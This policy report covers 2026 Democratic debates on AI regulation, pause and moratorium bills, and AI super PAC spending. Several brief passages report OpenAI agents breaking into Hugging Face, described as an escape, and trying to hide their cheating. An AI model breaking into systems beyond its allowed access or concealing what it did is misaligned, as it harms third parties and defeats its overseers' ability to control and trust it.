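The advocacy groups had predicted in January that the commission's leaders would defer to the technology industry. In June those leaders sided with the unions against a bill that NetChoice, an industry group, broadly supported despite disliking the audits. That counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because blocking the bill also left the companies with no new federal duties. On 17 September Goldstein (2026) renewed the complaint in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, this time arguing that industry-funded political committees had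 given commission members unusually large support.

### Compromise or broader rules

Trahan and her allies thought Democrats should accept the law they could get. No AI bill could pass in 2026 without Republicans, who wanted preemption. "What I don't want is for Congress to not act," Trahan told Semafor in *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, because a couple of powerful private companies would then set the rules. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Peters called the draft an encouraging first step and said he wanted to hear from the people it would affect. The draft's duties were also mandatory, unlike the reviews Trump had ordered two days earlier.

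Opponents thought the draft conceded too much. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs ARI, said it would turn a floor into a ceiling. He meant that federal rules normally set a minimum that states can add to, but under the draft a state that discovered a new danger in 2027 could not regulate how companies built their models until the preemption expired. The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the bill a "giveaway" and gave it a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce it, the law would be "just words on paper".

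Under one enforcement provision, state attorneys general could have sued companies that broke the rules, but the federal government could have frozen any such lawsuit by filing its own case, the Washington Examiner reported. An administration that wanted to spare AI companies from regulation could have used that power to take over a state's case and settle it cheaply.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who votes with Democrats, was working on a much more ambitious proposal for a public fund that would own half of each major AI company. The government could use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions that hurt the public, and the profits could pay for dividends or programs like Medicare. Trump said that week that he would discuss government stakes with AI companies, so the idea was less partisan than it looked. Ownership would give the public far more power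 than an audit would, but it would also give the government a financial reason to want AI companies to grow quickly.

Both camps of House Democrats accepted that AI companies should have binding duties. They disagreed mainly about what would happen if the bill failed. If state legislatures kept passing good laws and a Democratic House could get a stronger bill in 2027, waiting was the better choice. But Trump would still be president in 2027, and his threats of lawsuits and lost funding might discourage the states from acting. In that case, waiting would gain the party nothing, and companies would keep building more powerful models with few rules.

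Trahan's concession had angered her own party, and her case for it also depended on winning Republican votes, but Republicans showed little sign of accepting the deal. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favored preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, not Obernolte, for AI legislation. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

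### The revised bill

The sponsors returned with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office announced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had caused the Hugging Face breach. Houchin cited the escape as the kind of incident that companies should have to disclose. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Peters said that he had supported the June draft to get a better bill and that researchers and advocates had helped produce one. Subramanyam conceded that the bill was "not perfect" but wanted one that could pass the current Congress and get the president's signature.

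ARI agreed that the sponsors had dealt with some of the critics' concerns, in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It still had serious objections, mostly about preemption. The main differences between the two texts were these:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers, with duties that rise with their size |
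| Checks by outsiders | Licensed private auditors, twice a year | Independent audits and ongoing assessments |
| State laws overridden | Laws on the development of AI models | Laws on transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | No federal veto over release | Developer decides on release, but the government can halt deployment |
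| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | No channel for reporting violations, according to ARI |

The sponsors had narrowed the preemption but made it permanent. Carson's most practical complaint was that state laws would lose their force as soon as the bill became law, while the new private auditors would take years to organize. In the meantime, a company could have neither a state regulator nor a working federal auditor checking on it. Congress could fix this fairly easily by delaying preemption until the auditors were ready. One of the comments that Trahan's side collected, which Capitol Releases republished, asked for this. Another commenter who had disliked the June draft now called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date".

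The bill then went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Whitford's *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (2026) reported that Trahan urged the committee on 1 September to take it up, calling the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt". A day later, Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (2026) reported that Republican leaders wanted to spend the rest of the session on bills that Congress had to pass, such as the annual defense bill.

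### "MIA" in August

Less than three months before the midterms, the Axios column *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* called the party's silence on AI "a failure of leadership". The columnist recalled asking Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts at a dinner in May what Democrats would do differently on AI if they won Congress, "even just something small". Markey said they would hold hearings. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had said around the same time that lawmakers badly needed people who work in AI to help them "figure it out."

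The columnist admitted that AI was not a top issue for most voters, apart from the link between data centers and electricity bills, and that parties rarely write new platforms for midterms. The columnist complained that voters knew the party's position on taxes, health care and antitrust but had no idea what most Democrats wanted to do about AI models, AI in schools or lost jobs. The column described the party's ideas so far as one-off proposals, usually from its left wing.

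The columnist was right about the caucus as a whole but undersold Trahan, who was not a left-winger and had a detailed bill. Only a few Democrats supported her bill, and the commission that was supposed to speak for the others was months from finishing its work.

Markey's answer was also more substantial than it sounded, since a new majority could hold hearings on its own. Some House Democrats were already asking for hearings. On 10 August, Greg Casar of Texas, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led 18 members in asking Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. They claimed that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the dangers (Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026).

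### Jeffries asks for a slowdown

Coxon's resignation on 8 September changed the mood in the House within days. By Friday, 11 September, Sam Liccardo of California was circulating a letter that asked Johnson to bring the House back "immediately" and keep it in session to work on AI, according to *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026). Fellow Democrats George Whitesides of California, Trahan and Lieu had signed it. That was the day after the fundraiser and two days before Obama's remarks there became public, so their publication cannot have prompted the letter. Members of both parties had suggested similar steps that week in response to the warnings from Anthropic's researchers.

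On ABC's *This Week* on Sunday, 13 September, Jeffries called for decisive action "so that we can slow down, as the CEOs have recently acknowledged", and protect the public, ABC News reported. In December he had wanted to protect the public from people who would misuse AI, but now he wanted AI companies themselves to develop it more slowly. This also went further than Obama's published remarks.

Jeffries did not say how Congress would slow AI companies down, and the leading Democratic proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would not do so directly. A failed audit might delay a release, but the bill set no limit on how fast companies could develop new models. Trahan had promoted it as a way to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive."

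AI was not yet central to Jeffries's campaign message either. When the host, George Stephanopoulos, asked whether he was sure of becoming Speaker, Jeffries described what Democrats would do with the House, listing the cost of living, gas, groceries, housing, health care and corruption. He did not include AI, though he had called for urgent action on it in the same interview.

He did say that the caucus would meet on Tuesday, 15 September, and that action on AI would be a "high priority" there. Other members had already begun to act before the meeting. On Monday, Gold (2026) reported in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* that Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was gathering signatures for a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort to set rules for AI. The same day, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) quoted Liccardo's letter, whose signers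 granted that people could disagree about how to regulate AI but not about "the imperative for Congress to act".

### 107 signatures

On Wednesday, the day after the planned caucus meeting, Liccardo and his colleagues sent Johnson their letter, signed by 107 Democrats, about half the caucus. They asked him to cancel the seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026). The House was due to leave on 17 September and return on 9 November, after the midterms.

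The version of the letter that Solender saw mentioned several bipartisan bills as deserving debate and action, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The latter, by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require all AI systems to keep some way for humans to slow them or shut them down. The two bills would work together reasonably well, because a shutdown switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and outside audits and prompt incident reports make that more likely.

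The signers asked Congress to act "with these proposals or any other variants" rather than insisting on either bill. They wanted it to stay in session until it "advances" meaningful safeguards, which could mean something short of a final law. This wording allowed Lieu and Trahan to lead the letter together three months after Lieu had rejected Trahan's draft, because they could agree that the House should vote before they agreed on what it should pass. The 107 signatures therefore show how many Democrats wanted Congress to do something about AI, but not how many would have voted for the FRONTIER Act with its preemption of state laws.

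Trahan and Lieu also appeared on Wednesday with Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California to release a separate letter to both Johnson and Jeffries. All four said voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) presented the effort as bipartisan, and Beyer said many members of both parties wanted their leaders to deal with AI before they left for two months.

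A spokesperson for Johnson gave Solender no comment on the first version of the letter. On 16 September Johnson signaled that the recess would go ahead. He had planned one AI-related vote for that week, on a bill to stop data centers from raising Americans' energy costs. The bill addressed the complaint about AI most familiar to voters, but not whether companies could control their models.

On 17 September, as House members left Washington, Jeffries discussed the Hugging Face breach at a press event with his deputies, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar. Clark said AI was "not a Republican or Democratic issue". Liccardo was more combative, saying that Johnson was shutting Congress down and that Americans needed "action, not vacation".

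The request had substance. Republicans had co-sponsored both of the bills it mentioned, the texts already existed, and a House vote would have forced members of both parties to take a public position before the election. As Trahan said, "We have legislative proposals ready." Some of the signers may still have been happy to be refused. They had no power to keep the House open, and Johnson's refusal gave them a line of attack seven weeks before the election. They also knew that a bill would still need the Senate and Trump, who had been dismissing the danger all week.

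Jeffries held the same position afterward, dismissing Trump's voluntary safety pact with the industry as "entirely unenforceable". Obama had written something similar about voluntary standards.

### Caucus Pulse

In November a news story raised doubts about whether Jeffries's office had been as firm in private as in public. On the 19th, the day after House Democrats nominated Jeffries for Speaker by 251 votes to 11, The Washington Sun reported that one of his staff had built an AI program called Caucus Pulse to track Democratic members' public statements. The Sun had found the source code in a public repository. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), published in Newsweek, recounts the story.

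The staffer had built the program largely with Anthropic's Claude and had paid the social media site X for posts from hundreds of accounts, mostly those of House members and journalists. According to its code, the program had processed 114,647 posts over about six weeks. It sorted Democrats into factions, flagged racist attacks on Jeffries, recorded which members defended him, and wrote one-liners he could use against Republicans.

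After Coxon's resignation in September, it also generated a memo recommending that Jeffries pursue "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". The memo suggested that he avoid repeating Coxon's concerns, because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Coxon had just left Anthropic, which also made the model the staffer relied on.

Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and had never used its material. His spokesperson, Christie Stephenson, said that a staffer had "conducted a short-lived experiment with AI in a personal capacity", without official resources, and that the office was handling the matter internally. The office also said that it had spent about $5,300 on OpenAI and Anthropic tools since January 2025, and that the House allows staff to use AI to monitor public information.

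The project was described as personal, but instructions in the program's code described its user as a "research analyst in the House Democratic Leader's research and writing shop", according to *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* (Walker, 2026). The two descriptions are compatible, since someone could build a tool for their job in their own time and at their own expense. But the staffer clearly meant the program to help with work for Jeffries.

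Critics on the right and the left accused Jeffries of hypocrisy for criticizing an industry whose products his staff used. This is the weakest complaint. Nathan Sanders, the data scientist who wrote about AI in the midterms with Schneier, told Newsweek that members of Congress should be able to both use and regulate new technology. Jason Goldman, who was chief digital officer in Obama's White House, noted that collecting press clippings is an old job in political communications. Members may reasonably care more that the program kept a record of who defended their leader.

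The September memo matters less because Jeffries's public statements that month contradicted its advice. He repeated the chief executives' call for a slowdown five days after Coxon's warning, and on 17 September he appeared with his deputies to press for legislation before the recess. These statements support his office's denial, but they don't show what advice he heard in private.

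## The proposed AI pause and the 2028 presidential field

Jeffries called for a slowdown without saying how the government would do it. Bernie Sanders proposed two ways, the most drastic on the Democratic side. In March 2026 he called for a ban on building data centers, and in September he called for a halt to the development of advanced AI. He defended both proposals by quoting the fears of AI executives.

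### The data center moratorium

Sanders introduced the moratorium bill on 25 March, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version with nine cosponsors on 24 June (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

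The bill would stop companies from building new AI data centers or upgrading existing ones. The March draft, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), defines an AI data center as any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, or any site above 20 megawatts (roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes) that has the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Existing data centers could keep running, so OpenAI could keep training new models on the computers it already had.

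The moratorium has no end date. Before it could end, Congress would have to pass laws requiring the government to approve AI products before their release, prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Data centers built afterward could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. One of the new laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Using the filibuster, 41 senators opposed to data centers could block such a law and keep the moratorium in place indefinitely.

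The Energy Department would enforce the ban through inspections, subpoenas and the power to make future permits depend on compliance. The draft sets no fines. It would ban exports of AI chips and other AI data center hardware to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country would qualify at first, so American chipmakers would probably lose most of their foreign AI customers.

In March 2026, the Associated Press judged the AI data center moratorium bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

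### The AI pause

By August, Sanders was asking AI chief executives to stop building machines that people cannot control. On 3 September, a week before Obama's fundraiser, he announced a bill that would force them to stop. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human. He and Greg Casar released the bill's details on 23 September.

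The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Casar and Sanders, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. The pause would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. After that, a company would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

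The department would monitor frontier models at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A corporate death penalty usually means the government dissolves a company or takes away its right to do business.

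The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI researchers usually call a system that only matches human performance artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the permanent ban could cover a product already on sale. The department would then have to oversee the product's destruction, one of the duties listed in the summary.

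The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans. Existing models arguably have this ability already. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. Congress could narrow these definitions, but under the current wording, a company could not be sure whether the bill would pause its next model or ban its current one.

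The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who would nominate the head of the new department. Under Trump, a secretary who shared his view of AI's dangers could write weak rules and end the pause within months. A slow or badly funded department could leave companies waiting for years.

### The arguments for stopping

Sanders's main argument for the AI pause is that the companies have admitted the problem. He told reporters that if their leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. His office pointed out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. It also noted that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023.

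This is a good argument because it holds the companies to a standard they wrote themselves. But Sanders's office went too far in claiming that none of them had taken meaningful steps to honor it. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* noted that in August, before Sanders announced the bill, Altman had said OpenAI had temporarily paused some of its training. OpenAI could, however, resume that training whenever it chose. Casar objected to relying on voluntary commitments, saying that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry."

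Some AI company employees also endorsed the bill, though it could halt their employers' most valuable work. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the most likely result of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Other people regard such predictions as a form of advertising, because they imply that the technology is very powerful, and would rather the government dealt with harms that have already happened.

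The case for the data center moratorium rests more on electricity bills. When a utility expands the grid to serve a huge new customer, it can spread the cost across everyone's rates. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* says that one in four New Yorkers already cannot afford their energy bills. By May 2026, data centers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to New York's grid, and more than 8 gigawatts of those requests had arrived in 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

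Regulators could, however, address high electricity bills without a ban by charging data centers the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, and Democrats in Congress already had a bill with that aim. A temporary moratorium makes more sense as a way to stop new costs from piling up while regulators write those rules.

Ocasio-Cortez gave broader reasons, including sexual deepfakes and immigration agents' use of AI to surveil Americans. A construction ban would not directly address either, because both are possible with existing data centers. But it would give companies that wanted to expand a reason to accept AI laws they would otherwise fight.

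Supporters of a moratorium also appeal to local consent. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said companies had "shoved" data centers "down the throats of communities", and the moratorium bill would eventually give communities a veto. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, used the same principle against a moratorium. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reported that he said a community that supported a data center should be free to have one. A national ban would overrule towns that want the tax revenue, though they have as good a claim to local consent as towns that want to keep their farmland.

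### China, jobs and enforcement

The most serious objection to an AI pause is that China would keep developing AI. Trump repeated his argument about the AI race at the United Nations on 22 September, saying that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Such a lead would help Sanders's case, because a country far ahead would risk less from a short pause than one barely ahead. But Sanders's bill sets no limit on the length of the pause.

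Sanders argued for cooperation instead, citing Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports an agreement with China better than it supports Sanders's timetable. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy missiles together, with inspections on both sides, whereas Sanders would stop American companies first and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries.

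The executives he quotes attached the same condition. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to support a pause if other countries and companies paused too. Amodei had favored trying to slow down if other countries did the same. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had called in early September for a verifiable deal between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

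The moratorium has more immediate costs. Politicians of both parties had long welcomed data centers for their construction jobs and local tax revenue. Ed Nadeau, who leads a New York association of pipe trades unions, had members who had trained for years to build them. Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* quotes him as saying, "We want these jobs." He accepted everything in the state's bill except the freeze. Sanders's bill would require union jobs at data centers built later, but that would not give pipefitters work during the moratorium.

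The tax argument is weaker in states that exempt data center equipment from sales tax, because they have less revenue to lose if a company never builds. In WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026), Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, said many state legislatures were considering whether to pause or end tax breaks for data centers.

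The AI pause would be much harder to enforce than the moratorium. Inspectors can find a large building with its own grid connection, but training an advanced model looks from the outside much like other heavy computing, and an existing data center can do both. To enforce the pause, the new department would need expert staff with access to companies' computers and internal records. It would also have to decide when an improvement to an existing model counted as "advanced AI development".

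### What New York did

New York went further than any other state. In early June its legislature passed a bill that included a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers above 20 megawatts, according to *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), from the senator's office. The Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban* noted that Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had suggested local governments were better placed to make these decisions. On 14 July she issued an executive order with a higher threshold of 50 megawatts. Her office said this was quicker than working out the bill's details with legislators, and that she might still sign the bill.

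New York's order is narrower than the phrase "statewide moratorium" implies. It directs the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits, such as those for wetlands or air pollution. It exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and projects whose applications were complete before 14 July. It doesn't affect local permits, so a developer who needed only a town's approval could still build a 100-megawatt data center. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) stressed that the order was not a blanket ban. The law firm also considered it unsettled whether a governor has the power to suspend permits this way.

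Hochul described the pause as lasting about a year, but her order has no end date and remains in force until a state agency finishes a study of how data centers affect electricity, water, air and nearby communities. Unlike Sanders's moratorium, it can therefore end without a new law, and it does not address the safety of AI models.

The pause was still in place on 2 December, when supporters rallied for the legislature's stricter bill. The bill was then on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. If she signs it with its 20-megawatt threshold intact, New York's restrictions will also cover projects between 20 and 50 megawatts, which developers may have sized to stay under her 50-megawatt limit.

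Hughes reported that lawmakers in 15 states were considering data center bans in July, but that none had been in effect at the start of the month. Outside New York, Maine came closest, when its legislature approved a moratorium and Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) noted that counties and towns had enacted most of the existing restrictions. Developers therefore have plenty of other places to build, which is why Blakeman warned that a moratorium would make New York less competitive. A national moratorium would remove that problem but create a larger one, because developers would look abroad.

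### What the 2028 hopefuls said

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call to stop developing AI that people cannot control, whether they wanted a data center moratorium, and whether regulation could cause the country to lose its lead in AI. None endorsed the AI pause, and about half did not respond. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna had expressed support for pausing data centers.

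The table gives the main answers, along with three later statements that Cappelletti and Roll Call reported.

| Name | Position | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rahm Emanuel, former mayor of Chicago | "A pause is fine — but then what?" | August |
| Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Led the House data center moratorium bill; no comment on the AI pause | August |
| Rep. Ro Khanna | Data center pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin; no direct answer on the AI pause | August |
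| Rep. Ro Khanna | Agreement with China on inspections and safety standards | 23 September |
| Sen. Mark Kelly | No data centers where communities don't want them | August |
| Sens. Cory Booker and Chris Van Hollen | Make data centers pay their own energy costs | August |
| Sen. Chris Murphy | Pointed to an essay calling talk of ethical AI "whitewash" | August |
| Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg | No response | August |
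| Gov. Gavin Newsom of California | No response | August |
| Gov. Gavin Newsom of California | Order to speed up a state AI oversight law | 18 September |
| Gov. Wes Moore of Maryland | Announced a plan to regulate AI | 22 September |

Most of those who answered talked about data centers, which voters can see and which governors and members of Congress have dealt with before. Khanna had changed his position on them, and so had two governors who were reluctant to back a moratorium. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had begun to attack "irresponsible" data centers, and JB Pritzker of Illinois had revoked their tax breaks. Ocasio-Cortez's silence on the AI pause is more telling, since she was Sanders's partner on the moratorium. She may have been waiting for a bill, because in August Sanders had only appealed to chief executives.

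Almost no one criticized Obama either. Emanuel came closest, asking a fair question about an appeal that had no plan behind it. Sanders offered an answer on AI safety in his September bill, which would create a new department to write rules during the pause. Emanuel's own answer was about energy. He wanted faster permits and a requirement that large technology companies pay for grid upgrades, but he said nothing about how to control a dangerous model.

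Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought the hopefuls were "overly cautious" and imagined Vice President Vance getting ahead of them by endorsing a data center moratorium. That was plausible, since some Republican midterm candidates already supported one. But endorsing one would put Vance at odds with Trump, who had championed data centers. Carlson suspected that some Democrats were waiting for the midterm results before taking a position.

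On 18 September, a month after ignoring Axios's questions, Newsom issued an order meant to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Moore announced a plan four days later. Both acted after Obama's remarks became public, but also after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so Obama may have had little influence on them. Newsom's order carries more weight than a campaign promise because it is backed by a state law, which Congress could still override.

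### A forum for the center-left

Candidates may get help with a plan from the American Innovation Policy Forum, which former Obama and Biden administration officials launched before the midterms to define a center-left position on AI in time for 2028. Its founder, Alex Roark, worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative*. The article does not mention any role for Obama.

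The forum planned to hold listening sessions around the country and turn what it heard into policy recommendations. Its fellows were to start briefing lawmakers in the fall, with advice from a council of former senior officials and other experts. Roark cited a data center in Utah as an example of what goes wrong without such conversations. He said its backers proposed it the same month the governor asked residents to save water during a heat wave, and the project was later scaled back.

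The listening sessions resemble the public conversation that Obama asked Jeffries to organize. The sessions are probably better suited to discussing data centers than frontier models. Residents can explain what a project would do to their water supply, but few can say how the government should test a model for hacking ability. Roark wanted the forum to go beyond data centers and produce a national framework for AI regulation, and for that it will depend much more on its experts.

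### Who has a clear plan

On safety, Sanders's superintelligence bill comes closest to the "very clear plan" Obama asked for from the 2028 candidates. It names an enforcer, sets penalties and requires approval before release, though its definitions need work. But Sanders is 85, and none of the likely candidates had endorsed his call for a pause when Axios asked. The bill also has no program for people who lose their jobs to AI.

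The moratorium bill that Ocasio-Cortez leads in the House covers jobs only as a condition for ending the ban. It requires future laws that prevent displacement and share the industry's wealth, but leaves the details to Congress. A candidate who ran on it would still have to say whether that meant a tax, a public fund or limits on layoffs. Newsom has the strongest record of action on safety, through a law limited to what California has the authority to regulate. Khanna's call for inspections with China addresses the best objection to a pause, but it is only one sentence long. As of early December, none of them had publicly combined a safety proposal with an economic one in the detail that Obama's words would require.

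## Candidates who ran on AI and the money for and against them

Some candidates for Congress had made AI a large part of their campaigns months before Obama spoke, while the 2028 hopefuls could wait for the midterm results before committing themselves on the issue. Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* described several of these congressional candidates. Luke Bronin, who was challenging a Democratic incumbent in Connecticut, wanted retraining, investment in education, and taxes that would spread the wealth from AI. Andrew Mamo, a strategist for House and Senate campaigns, said candidates were responding to parents' worries about screen time and mental health.

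### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI models that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

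The legislature had first passed a stronger version that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul got that ban removed in negotiations, so the final law mainly requires disclosure. Under a law of this kind, officials would learn quickly about an accident like the July breach at Hugging Face, but they would not be able to stop a release.

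Bores's campaign plan was broader than his law. According to Axios, it covered children's safety, data privacy, deepfakes, data centers and jobs as well as frontier models. Bores had therefore addressed safety, children and jobs well before Obama raised those three subjects in his answer to Jeffries.

The RAISE Act also made him a target. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include investors in OpenAI, had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Bores warned that such spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Then groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million to help him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million.

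The final sums were higher. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and that Public First, the network Anthropic supports, spent about $15 million for him. A Greek account of the race, hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες*, put total spending at $27 million and called the fight a draw.

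Bores lost the primary on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. Leading the Future had wanted him to lose, but its money probably did not cause his defeat. Public First alone spent nearly twice as much as his opponents in the industry, so Bores should have won if spending had decided the race. An observer quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and took this as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible.

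Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry group had only replaced one supporter of regulation with another. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that it was "still pretty early" to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure. He thought the other side had wanted to claim that it had elected a prominent champion of AI regulation, which it could not do either.

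### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future and Public First are networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. They must report to the Federal Election Commission what they spend for or against each candidate. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to Stan. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The group says it supports regulation, though in practice it favors light rules, and it wants Congress to pass one national law that overrides state laws.

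Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. In February, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit related to Public First, because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", WYSU (2026) reported. The nonprofit's priorities include preserving states' power to regulate AI and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). It also wants companies that build advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Brad Carson of ARI also speaks for Public First.

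The two networks were fighting over whether federal AI rules should replace state ones, the question that had divided House Democrats in June. Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in elections, told the public radio station that the conflict also mirrored the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. In Manhattan, one company's allies ran advertisements for Bores and the other's ran advertisements against him.

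Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave the nonprofit money on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may not have limited the network much, because using Anthropic's money for other work leaves more of other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million in one reporting period to a super PAC that had spent heavily on Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First.

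Super PACs that favor AI safety rules or oppose the AI industry more generally outspent Leading the Future and its allies by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage. White's tracker shows $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The totals differ because the two trackers do not include exactly the same committees. In July, Axios had described the safety groups as far behind in fundraising. Leading the Future was outspent both because of the size of its opponents' donations and because it chose not to spend some of its money, with just over $20 million left after the election.

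### AI money for Democrats

Federal law bars companies from giving money directly to candidates for Congress, so AI companies' support for Democrats comes through executives, employee-funded political committees, nonprofits and super PACs. Much of it is advertising that the candidates did not ask for.

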